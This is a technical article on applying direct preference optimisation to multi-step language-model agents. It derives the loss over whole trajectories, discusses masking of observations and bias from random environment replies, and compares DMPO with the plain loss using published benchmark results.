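# Direct preference optimisation on whole trajectories, and the imitation term that keeps output formats intact

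## Background: agents, output formats and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model from comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two outputs, one better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. DPO needs neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model (a second network that scores outputs). Its inventors presented it in 2023 for single replies, such as a summary or an answer in a chat. Researchers now also apply it to agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools, clicking on web pages or running commands. An agent's output is harder to handle than a chat reply because it is a series of actions with the environment's replies in between, and a program must be able to read every action. If an agent picks the right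 tool but leaves out a closing bracket, the action may fail.

### How a language model acts

On its own, a language model only continues text. To make it an agent, engineers wrap it in a program, called the harness, that runs a loop. The harness gives the model a history, which contains the task, the available tools and what has happened so far. The model then writes some text, called the action. The harness parses the action by extracting a command in an agreed format, then passes the command to the environment, which might be a browser or a database. The environment returns an observation, such as a web page or an error message. The harness adds the action and the observation to the history and repeats the loop until the model issues a finishing action or runs out of steps.

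The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. In the notation of Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, it is

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T, o_T),$$

where $x$ is the task, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation that follows. The state $s_t$ is everything that precedes action $t$. The model then amounts to a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state.

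Most agents write some reasoning before they act. *ReAct* (2022) made this pattern explicit and pointed out that a thought does not affect the environment, so it brings no observation. The thought still affects the agent because it stays in the history. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, train web agents whose every response has five tagged parts: thinking, a plan, the number of the current plan step, notes to remember, and an action. Only the action reaches the browser. One web page can fill thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), so the harness drops old pages and keeps the agent's responses. The agent therefore loses any fact from a dropped page that it did not write down.

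Suppose that Yusuf Rossi, a customer of an online shop, asks an agent where his order is. The agent needs three actions: find his account, fetch the order, send him an answer. Each action consists of a reasoning block between a pair of tags, then a tool call between another pair of tags. The call is in JSON, a common notation for structured data. For the first action it could be this one, which follows an example that Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, take from a benchmark of customer-service tasks:

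```
{"name": "find_user_id_by_name_zip",
 "arguments": {"zip": "19122", "last_name": "Rossi", "first_name": "Yusuf"}}
```

The environment returns the user's identifier, 123, and the second action calls a tool named `get_order` with that identifier. Some tokens in such an action specify the decision, and the rest only provide structure.

| Part of the first action | In the example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
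| Tags around the reasoning and around the call | an opening and a closing tag for each | format |
| Reasoning | "I need his account before I can see the order." | content |
| Punctuation of the JSON | braces, quotation marks, colons, commas | format |
| Field names | `name`, `arguments`, `first_name`, `last_name`, `zip` | format |
| Tool name | `find_user_id_by_name_zip` | content |
| Values | `Yusuf`, `Rossi`, `19122` | content |
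| End marker | a token that closes the model's turn | format |

The line between content and format is a little fuzzy. A tool name is content, since choosing the tool is the decision, but a misspelt tool name stops the harness just as a missing brace does. Chen and Yuille make the distinction precise by separating a latent decision from its rendering. They write this same call in four ways, with or without a particular pair of tags and with either the tool's original name or a new one that the instructions also use. The decision is the same in all four, but a harness that expects one format may be unable to read another.

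A parse failure occurs when the harness cannot read an output as a valid action. Ishmam and Marino write that "a missing tag costs the whole step". Small failure rates add up over a trajectory. If each action independently parses with probability 0.99, a run of twenty actions has no parse failures only about 82% of the time.

### Learning by imitation

The obvious way to teach all this is to show the model good trajectories and train it to reproduce the actions. Researchers call this imitation, behavioural cloning or supervised fine-tuning, and *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes it as the way most language agents learn. The trajectories come from people or from a stronger model. The loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions, token by token:

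$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j}\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of action $t$, and $a_{t,<j}$ are the tokens before it in the same action. Observations appear in the state but not in the loss. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) masks them out because the agent should not learn to predict the environment's replies.

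Every action token has the same weight in this sum, whether it is a brace or a customer's name, but tokens to which the model gives lower probability contribute more loss. A token at probability 0.99 contributes about 0.01, and a token at probability 0.1 contributes about 2.3. A badly learned format therefore produces a large loss at the tokens where it goes wrong, and that loss shrinks once the model has the format right.

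The choice of tokens in the sum affects performance. Ishmam and Marino compared training a model to imitate only the action part of a response with training it to imitate the full response, including reasoning and notes. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 1.0% of their web tasks before training, 9.7% after imitating only actions and 29.8% after imitating full responses.

Li and colleagues trained a model of the same size to imitate trajectories from a stronger one, in which an agent repairs software and must end by submitting a patch. The share of test tasks on which the model submitted a patch rose from 52.1% to 97.6%, and the share it solved rose from 11.2% to 22.9%. The success rate among submitted patches rose only from about 21% to about 23%, though the extra submissions may come from harder tasks, so this doesn't prove that the model's judgement didn't improve. Li and colleagues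 describe the change as learning the submission format. That is fair if "format" includes the habit of finishing, because before training most of the runs without a submission had run out of steps or context, and only 3.8% of them failed mainly through errors in using tools.

A weakness of imitation is that the model trains on states the expert reached but acts in states it reaches itself. One wrong action can lead to a state unlike anything in the training data, where the next action is more likely to be wrong as well, a problem known as compounding errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in states that the expert visits, its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$, where one step costs at most 1. The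 bound is quadratic in $T$ because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each can raise the cost of up to $T$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 20$, the bound allows an extra cost of 4, whereas mistakes that each affected a single step would add only 0.2 on average.

The bound is a worst case, and theorists disagree more about when it applies than about the bound itself. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that imitation with the logarithmic loss above can avoid any dependence on the number of steps. Their result requires the total reward to stay within a fixed range. It also requires the model class to contain the expert's policy and to have a complexity that does not grow with the length of the task. The assumption that the class contains the expert's policy matters most. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical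 Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that when no model in the class can represent the expert, the error of next-token training can grow with sequence length even if the class contains a good model. One such case they name is training a weaker student to copy a powerful teacher, which is how many agents learn.

Measurements on real agents also suggest that errors compound in practice. Lauffer and colleagues turned software-repair trajectories into numerical vectors and found that the student's drifted further from the expert's as the run went on. Li and colleagues measured the divergence between their student's token probabilities and the teacher's in states that the student had reached. It fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in imitation, then rose again to about 0.126 as training continued. Overfitting could explain part of that rise.

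One remedy is DAgger, introduced by Ross and colleagues, in which the learner acts and an expert labels the states it reaches, but this requires an expert to be available during training. Another is to train the model on examples of mistakes, which imitation never does directly. Raising the probability of the expert's action lowers the total probability of all other actions, but the loss has no term for the particular wrong call that the model is likely to make.

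### From preferences to a penalised reward

In the example of Yusuf Rossi's order, the agent knows the identifier and must choose its second action. The right call is `get_order` with identifier 123. A plausible wrong call, which Chen and Yuille use as a mistake in one of their examples, is `get_product` with the same identifier, which returns an error. The two calls form a preference pair when the first is marked as better. Here $x$ is the text that the model has read, $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

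To learn from such pairs one needs a model of how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each output has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

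where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, which will turn out to be very convenient.

Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers first fitted a reward model to the preference data, then trained the language model to produce outputs with a high reward. A model that chases a learned reward without restraint ends up writing text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, so the recipe subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model after imitation:

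$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over outputs drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. For agents, the reference is often the policy produced by the imitation stage. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025), for example, uses the cloned agent as its reference.

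### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one can solve this objective analytically and skip the reward model. The argument is short, and Lambert works through the full algebra in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

Start by putting the reward inside the logarithm. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the objective equals

$$-\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

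The denominator looks like a probability distribution over outputs, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective can be written in terms of $\pi^*$ as $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It is the reference policy with each output reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

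For example, suppose that only two second actions are possible. The reference policy makes the wrong call with probability 0.6 and the right call with probability 0.4, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta = 1$. The reweighted values are 0.6 and $0.4e \approx 1.09$, which sum to $Z \approx 1.69$, so the optimal policy makes the right call with probability 0.64. Halving $\beta$ weakens the penalty for departing from the reference policy and raises that probability to 0.83.

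With two outputs $Z(x)$ is easy to compute. With every possible text in the sum it is hopeless, and for that reason the closed form alone is not much use in training. The trick is to read it backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward. The result contains a log-ratio, the log-probability of an output under a policy minus its log-probability under the reference, so it helps to give that a symbol:

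$$\rho_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ remains, but it depends only on the prompt. It cancels because both outputs in a preference pair share a prompt and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. In the two-action case, the log-ratios are about 0.48 for the right call and −0.52 for the wrong one. Their difference is 1, which equals the gap in reward and can be computed without $Z$.

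What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to choose the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. Write $\rho_\theta$ for the log-ratio of $\pi_\theta$, and define the margin

$$m_\theta = \beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big].$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big].$$

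The loss for each pair depends on four numbers, the log-probabilities of both outputs under the trained policy and under the reference. The reference never changes, so engineers can compute its two numbers in advance to save memory, as Lambert notes. If training begins from the reference policy, every margin starts at zero and the loss at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training then raises the log-probability of the preferred output from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the rejected one from −42 to −45. The log-ratios are now 2 and −3, the margin is 0.5, and the loss has fallen to about 0.47.

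The gradient shows what each update does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is one half at a margin of zero and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

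The derivation is exact only for an ideal policy that can take any form and for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, so training a network on a finite set of pairs gives an approximation. Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless found DPO at least as good as the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, in controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single messages. According to Lambert, the method appeared in May 2023, and the chat model Zephyr-β made it popular that October, after people had spent a few months working out that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 later used it or a variant.

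All of those early tests used one prompt and one uninterrupted reply. Part of a trajectory, however, comes from the environment, and two attempts at finding Yusuf Rossi's order are in the same state only until their actions or observations first differ. Does the constant still cancel when the comparison covers whole trajectories, and what does the loss compare then?

The correct and mistaken second actions in the example have the same tags, braces and field names, and the loss depends only on the margin. It is therefore unclear whether the comparison can teach the model these shared tokens if it has not yet learned them, or what keeps them in place as training widens the margin if it has.

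## Extending the objective from one response to a trajectory

Two attempts at finding Yusuf Rossi's order begin with the same task, tools and instructions. Suppose both first look up his account. One then calls `get_order` and tells him where the parcel is, while the other calls `get_product`, receives an error and gives him a wrong answer. By the third action the attempts are in different states, since one history contains an order and the other an error message. DPO for single responses removes the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ because both responses have the same prompt, but the third actions here follow different histories.

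### A constant at every step

The obvious extension treats each action as a response to its state and applies the single-response result once per step. The reward of action $t$ would then be

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log Z(s_t),$$

where $\rho$ is the log-ratio, as before. Adding up the rewards of each trajectory and subtracting one total from the other leaves

$$\beta\Big[\sum_t \log Z(s^w_t) - \sum_t \log Z(s^l_t)\Big],$$

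where $w$ marks the preferred trajectory and $l$ the rejected one. Terms cancel only where the two trajectories pass through the same states. The others remain, and nobody can compute them, because each $Z(s)$ is a sum over all possible texts. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, take this as proof that the usual penalty on the policy cannot give a DPO loss for several turns, and they replace the penalty with another.

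The extension itself contains a mistake, though. The formula comes from a problem in which the model writes one output and stops. In a longer task, an action also affects which state comes next. For example, looking up the account earns no reward, but the agent cannot fetch the order without it. An optimal policy therefore has to count the future reward available after an action as well as the immediate reward. Once the formula includes future reward, most of the constants disappear.

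### Values that telescope

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extended the DPO objective to trajectories of individual tokens, a year after the original DPO paper. In its token-level decision process, the state is all the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition to the next state appends that token. Both outputs in a preference pair start from the same prompt and finish with an end marker, after which there is no more reward. The algebra is the same if an action is a whole tool call and the environment adds its reply, as long as each state and action allow only one reply.

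The objective is now the total reward of a trajectory minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty at every step. Two quantities are needed. The value $V^*(s)$ is the best average total, penalties included, that the agent can achieve from state $s$ onwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is what the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards. With only one possible reply,

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}),$$

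and the value after the final action is zero. In each state the agent faces the single-response problem again, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward, so the closed form carries over:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the normalising constant, in the place where $\beta \log Z(s)$ stood before. Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q^*$ gives

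$$\beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

(Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues include the reference policy's log-probability in $Q^*$, but they arrive at the same identity.) The log-ratio of an action thus measures the reward it earns at once plus the change it makes to the agent's prospects. Now add up the steps. Each intermediate value occurs twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

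$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_1).$$

Only the value of the starting state remains. Both trajectories start there, so this value cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did.

The two attempts at the order give a numerical example of the cancellation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the states have the values below.

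| Step | Preferred attempt | $\beta\rho$ | Rejected attempt | $\beta\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds the account; value goes from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 | finds the account; value goes from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | calls `get_order`; value goes from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | calls `get_product`; value goes from 0.7 to 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 3 | right answer; reward 1, value goes from 0.9 to 0 | 0.1 | wrong answer; reward 0, value goes from 0.3 to 0 | −0.3 |
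| Sum | | 0.5 | | −0.5 |

The sums differ by 1, which is the difference in reward. The calculation does not depend on the third actions being taken in the same state.

Replacing the unknown optimal policy with the model in training gives the trajectory loss. The margin is

$$m_\theta = \beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \rho_\theta(s^w_t,a^w_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \rho_\theta(s^l_t,a^l_t)\Big],$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of actions, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(m_\theta)$, averaged over pairs. Take a pair with two actions on each side, with log-ratios of 1.0 and 0.5 in the preferred trajectory, −0.5 and −2.0 in the rejected one, and $\beta = 0.1$. The sums are 1.5 and −2.5, so the margin is 0.40 and the loss is about 0.51. An action's log-ratio is itself a sum over its tokens, with equal weight for format and content, as in the imitation loss.

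An action that both trajectories take in the same state adds the same number to both sums and cancels out. In the order example, the loss therefore has no direct effect on the content or format of the account lookup.

The loss has a single sigmoid for each pair of trajectories, because the Bradley-Terry model compares their total rewards. Every action in the pair therefore gets the same factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ in its update. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a preference holds between the two outputs at every position, which moves the sum outside the sigmoid and gives each position its own factor. It also points out that the token-level analysis in *From r to Q* explains the original preference model without changing it.

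Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that a comparison of totals can, in principle, teach a model which action was at fault. With a suitable policy, the log-ratios can represent any assignment of rewards to tokens, up to changes that leave both the optimal policy and the preferences the same. To illustrate this, they changed the salary and the level of the position in a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on whole summaries, the log-ratios changed at the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it is an illustration rather than a measurement, and an agent's trajectory has far more places where the fault could lie than a short summary does. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which derives the same loss for agents that use tools, still calls its supervision coarse.

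### Why the loss leaves out observations

A trajectory also contains text that the model did not write. The probability of a whole trajectory under a policy is the product of the probabilities of the actions and those of the replies:

$$P_\pi(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The environment's probabilities $P(o_t \mid s_t,a_t)$ do not depend on the policy, so they cancel in the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, leaving only the action probabilities.

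A careless implementation can bring the observations back into the objective. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its context, including the tokens of an error message. Software written for single responses may sum over all of them, so training makes the model more likely to predict the observations in preferred trajectories and less likely to predict those in rejected ones. Masking the observations, as in imitation, fixes this by keeping them in the context but leaving them out of the sum.

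Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. Their models solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, reading the result and continuing, for up to six turns. The researchers first trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by imitation, then ran three rounds of preference training on pairs of attempts, one with a right final answer and one with a wrong answer. One version of the DPO loss included the interpreter's messages and the other masked them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and on the harder MATH.

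| Model | Imitation only: GSM8K / MATH | DPO without mask | DPO with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

The mask added between 1.1 and 2.5 points in each of the eight comparisons. When the researchers repeated them with KTO, a preference loss that takes single outputs labelled good or bad, the gain was 0.4 to 1.6 points. Training without a mask still improved on imitation every time. Xiong and colleagues suspect that long, strange messages, such as those from badly written code, do the most harm.

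### What remains when replies are random

The telescoping sum works because the value at the end of one step is the value at the start of the next. If the same action can bring different replies, the agent can only plan with an average, and the equation for $Q^*$ becomes

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

The values no longer cancel exactly. Xiong and colleagues derive what is left over. In the notation used here, the total reward is

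$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

Each term in the last sum measures the agent's luck, which is the value of the state it reached minus the value it could expect.

Suppose that `get_order` returns the order 80% of the time and times out otherwise, and that the next state is worth 0.9 after a reply and 0.4 after a time-out. The expected value is 0.8, so the residual is 0.1 after a reply and −0.4 after a time-out. If the agent acts equally well in both attempts, so that their log-ratios under the optimal policy add up to the same total, the rewards differ by 0.5 through luck alone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the lucky attempt is then preferred in 62% of comparisons. Because the trajectory loss has no term for luck, fitting these preferences raises the probability of whatever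 the agent did after the reply and lowers the probability of whatever it did after the time-out, even if retrying was the right action.

The residuals average zero over possible replies, but they remain in individual pairs. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the magnitude of the residuals' sum is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next state's value. For sixteen replies that each give a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the bound is 1.6. These are large values if the reward for success is 1.

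For their own task the residual is zero, since the same code gives the same result. They state that the loss is valid only under this condition and that otherwise it is biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy. (Their printed loss has the preferred and rejected trajectories swapped.) For random replies, they suggest training a network to estimate the values and using the estimated residual to correct each pair's margin. They leave this to future work, and it would give up some of DPO's simplicity.

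Software agents are close to the deterministic case because most commands give the same output when run twice, though a test suite whose result depends on timing or a network would break the assumption. In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) assume determinism in their derivation for agents that repair software, and they also train only on the text the model writes. Their loss adds a bonus for variety, which changes the exponent on the reference policy's probabilities. Training with this loss raised a 30-billion-parameter model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 43.8% after imitation to 49.8%.

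The assumption is much less plausible for an agent that talks to people. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) train agents for social scenarios such as negotiation, where the other party is a second language model whose replies are sampled at random. They note that an attempt may score higher because the partner behaved differently, which makes it hard to learn what the agent did right. The residual corresponds to this effect of the partner's behaviour.

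The proof also depends on the trajectory reaching its end, where the value is zero. Yu and colleagues limited training sequences to 18,000 tokens but allowed up to 131,072 when running the agent. If training cuts off a long trajectory at such a limit, the value of the state at the cut stays in the equation. It cancels only if the other trajectory stops at a state with the same value.

### DMPO: a penalty on the states an agent visits

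Shi and colleagues take a different route to a loss, which they call DMPO, for direct multi-turn preference optimisation. The usual penalty compares what two policies do in a given state. Theirs compares how often two policies visit each combination of state and action. This frequency is the occupancy measure. With steps numbered from 0, as in their paper, it is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} p_{T-1}(s,a)}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}},$$

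where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the denominator makes the total equal to 1.

The motivation is compounding errors. A penalty on the policy gives the agent no guidance in states that the expert never visited, so it may choose actions at random there. Shi and colleagues argue that a penalty on occupancy favours actions that lead back to familiar states. Their argument applies to the ideal objective, but their final loss still uses only the states in the recorded pairs, so it cannot directly correct the agent in other states.

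The derivation follows the one for single responses, with $d^\pi$ in place of $\pi$. The optimal occupancy is the reference occupancy reweighted by the exponentiated reward, and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)} + \beta \log Z.$$

This $Z$ is a single number for the whole problem, because an occupancy measure sums to one over all state-action pairs, not within each state. It still does not cancel if the trajectories have different lengths, because adding up discounted rewards over $T$ steps multiplies $\beta\log Z$ by $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = (1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's total by this factor before they apply the Bradley-Terry model. This length normalisation leaves exactly one $\beta\log Z$ on each side, so the two cancel.

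What remains is to express the occupancy ratio through the policy. A state contains its whole history, so an agent can reach step $t$ of a recorded trajectory in only one way, by taking all the recorded actions up to that point and receiving the recorded replies. The replies have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel. The logarithm of the occupancy ratio at step $t$ is thus the sum of the log-ratios of all actions from step 0 to step $t$. (The printed formula for this product omits the action at step $t$ itself, but the final result requires it.) An early action appears in the sum for its own step and again in the sum for every later step. Collecting the terms gives the log-ratio of action $t$ in a trajectory of $T$ actions the weight

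$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^{t}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T}}.$$

The DMPO margin is the plain margin with these weights in both sums. The first action always has weight 1, and later actions have less. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the weights on all later actions approach 0. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights approach a linear decline over the trajectory, from 1 for the first action to $1/T$ for the last.

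In the earlier example with two actions on each side, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives weights of 1 and $0.9 \times 0.1/0.19 \approx 0.47$. The preferred sum becomes $1.0 + 0.24 = 1.24$, the rejected sum becomes $-0.5 - 0.95 = -1.45$, and the margin falls from 0.40 to about 0.27. The second actions, where the two trajectories differ most, now contribute 0.12 to the margin instead of 0.25.

Discounting alone would not change the margin so much. If the objective discounts both rewards and penalties by $\gamma$ per step, the values still telescope under deterministic replies, and each log-ratio has the weight $\gamma^t$. The margin in the example would be 0.375. The ordinary penalty on the policy does not rule out a DPO loss either. Shi and colleagues maintain that it does, but they use the immediate reward where the future should count as well. Their own formal description of the task makes the next state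 a function of the current state and action, which is the deterministic case, although later formulas allow for chance.

DMPO avoids the assumption about replies, but its optimal occupancy may be impossible to achieve. If only the agent's second action earns a reward, the formula raises the frequency of that action but not the frequency of the first action that leads to it, relative to other first actions. No agent can do that, because it can't reach the second state more often without taking the first action more often. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in multi-turn dynamic environments in general, but that DMPO "serves as a good approximation" and is exact in many cases, which they don't specify.

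Ma and colleagues make two further objections. The first is that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and again in the sum of rewards. This is not clearly an error, because the factor $\gamma^t$ cancels in the occupancy ratio, so the recovered reward is undiscounted, and one may assume that preferences give less weight to later rewards. The second is that the length normalisation has no proof behind it, which is hard to answer. Dividing by length assumes that the better trajectory is the one with the higher discounted average reward per step, not the higher total, and the only reason to assume this is that it makes $Z$ cancel.

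### How DMPO performs

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in three simulated environments: WebShop, where an agent buys products to a specification; ScienceWorld, where it does elementary science experiments; and ALFWorld, where it does household tasks. They used expert trajectories as the preferred ones and took the rejected ones from a model trained by imitation. In the first, noisy setting, the rejected trajectories included attempts full of repeated actions or meaningless words. The scores are average rewards between 0 and 1 over three random seeds, and "unseen" marks kinds of task not in the training data.

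| Test set | Llama-2 7B: DPO | Llama-2 7B: DMPO | Mistral 7B: DPO | Mistral 7B: DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO is ahead in eight of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.025, and it trails by 0.041 on ALFWorld, the largest difference in either direction. Several of the gains with Mistral are no larger than the variation between seeds. DMPO also had more chances of a good result, because the researchers tried ten values of its additional coefficient, $\gamma$.

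A second setting removed the noisy attempts from the rejected trajectories. With Llama-2, imitation alone scored 0.631 on WebShop, 0.568 on ScienceWorld's seen tasks and 0.560 on its unseen tasks. ETO, an earlier method that uses the plain trajectory loss on attempts it collects in several rounds, scored 0.698, 0.685 and 0.611 on the same test sets. DMPO scored 0.701, 0.724 and 0.617. The plain loss in ETO therefore achieved most of DMPO's improvement over imitation, and DMPO was clearly better than ETO only on ScienceWorld's seen tasks.

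Ma and colleagues later compared the two losses on identical data from social scenarios, where agents are scored from 0 to 10 on reaching their goals. Playing against a copy of itself, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 8.29 with the plain loss and 8.28 with DMPO, up from 7.81 after imitation. Against GPT-4o, it scored 8.02 with the plain loss and 8.00 with DMPO. The theoretical difference between the losses had no visible effect in this comparison.

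### Trajectories of different lengths

The best evidence for DMPO is how it handles long rejected trajectories. Shi and colleagues divided the noisy rejected trajectories for ScienceWorld into three groups by length, with equal numbers of pairs. As the rejected trajectories got longer, Mistral's score fell quickly under the plain loss but stayed roughly stable under DMPO. They attribute this stability to the length normalisation. Another possible explanation is that DMPO gives late actions little weight, and the late actions in a long noisy attempt may well be repetitive. Shi and colleagues also found that a smaller $\gamma$ worked best with noisy data and a larger one with clean data, which fits this second explanation at least as well.

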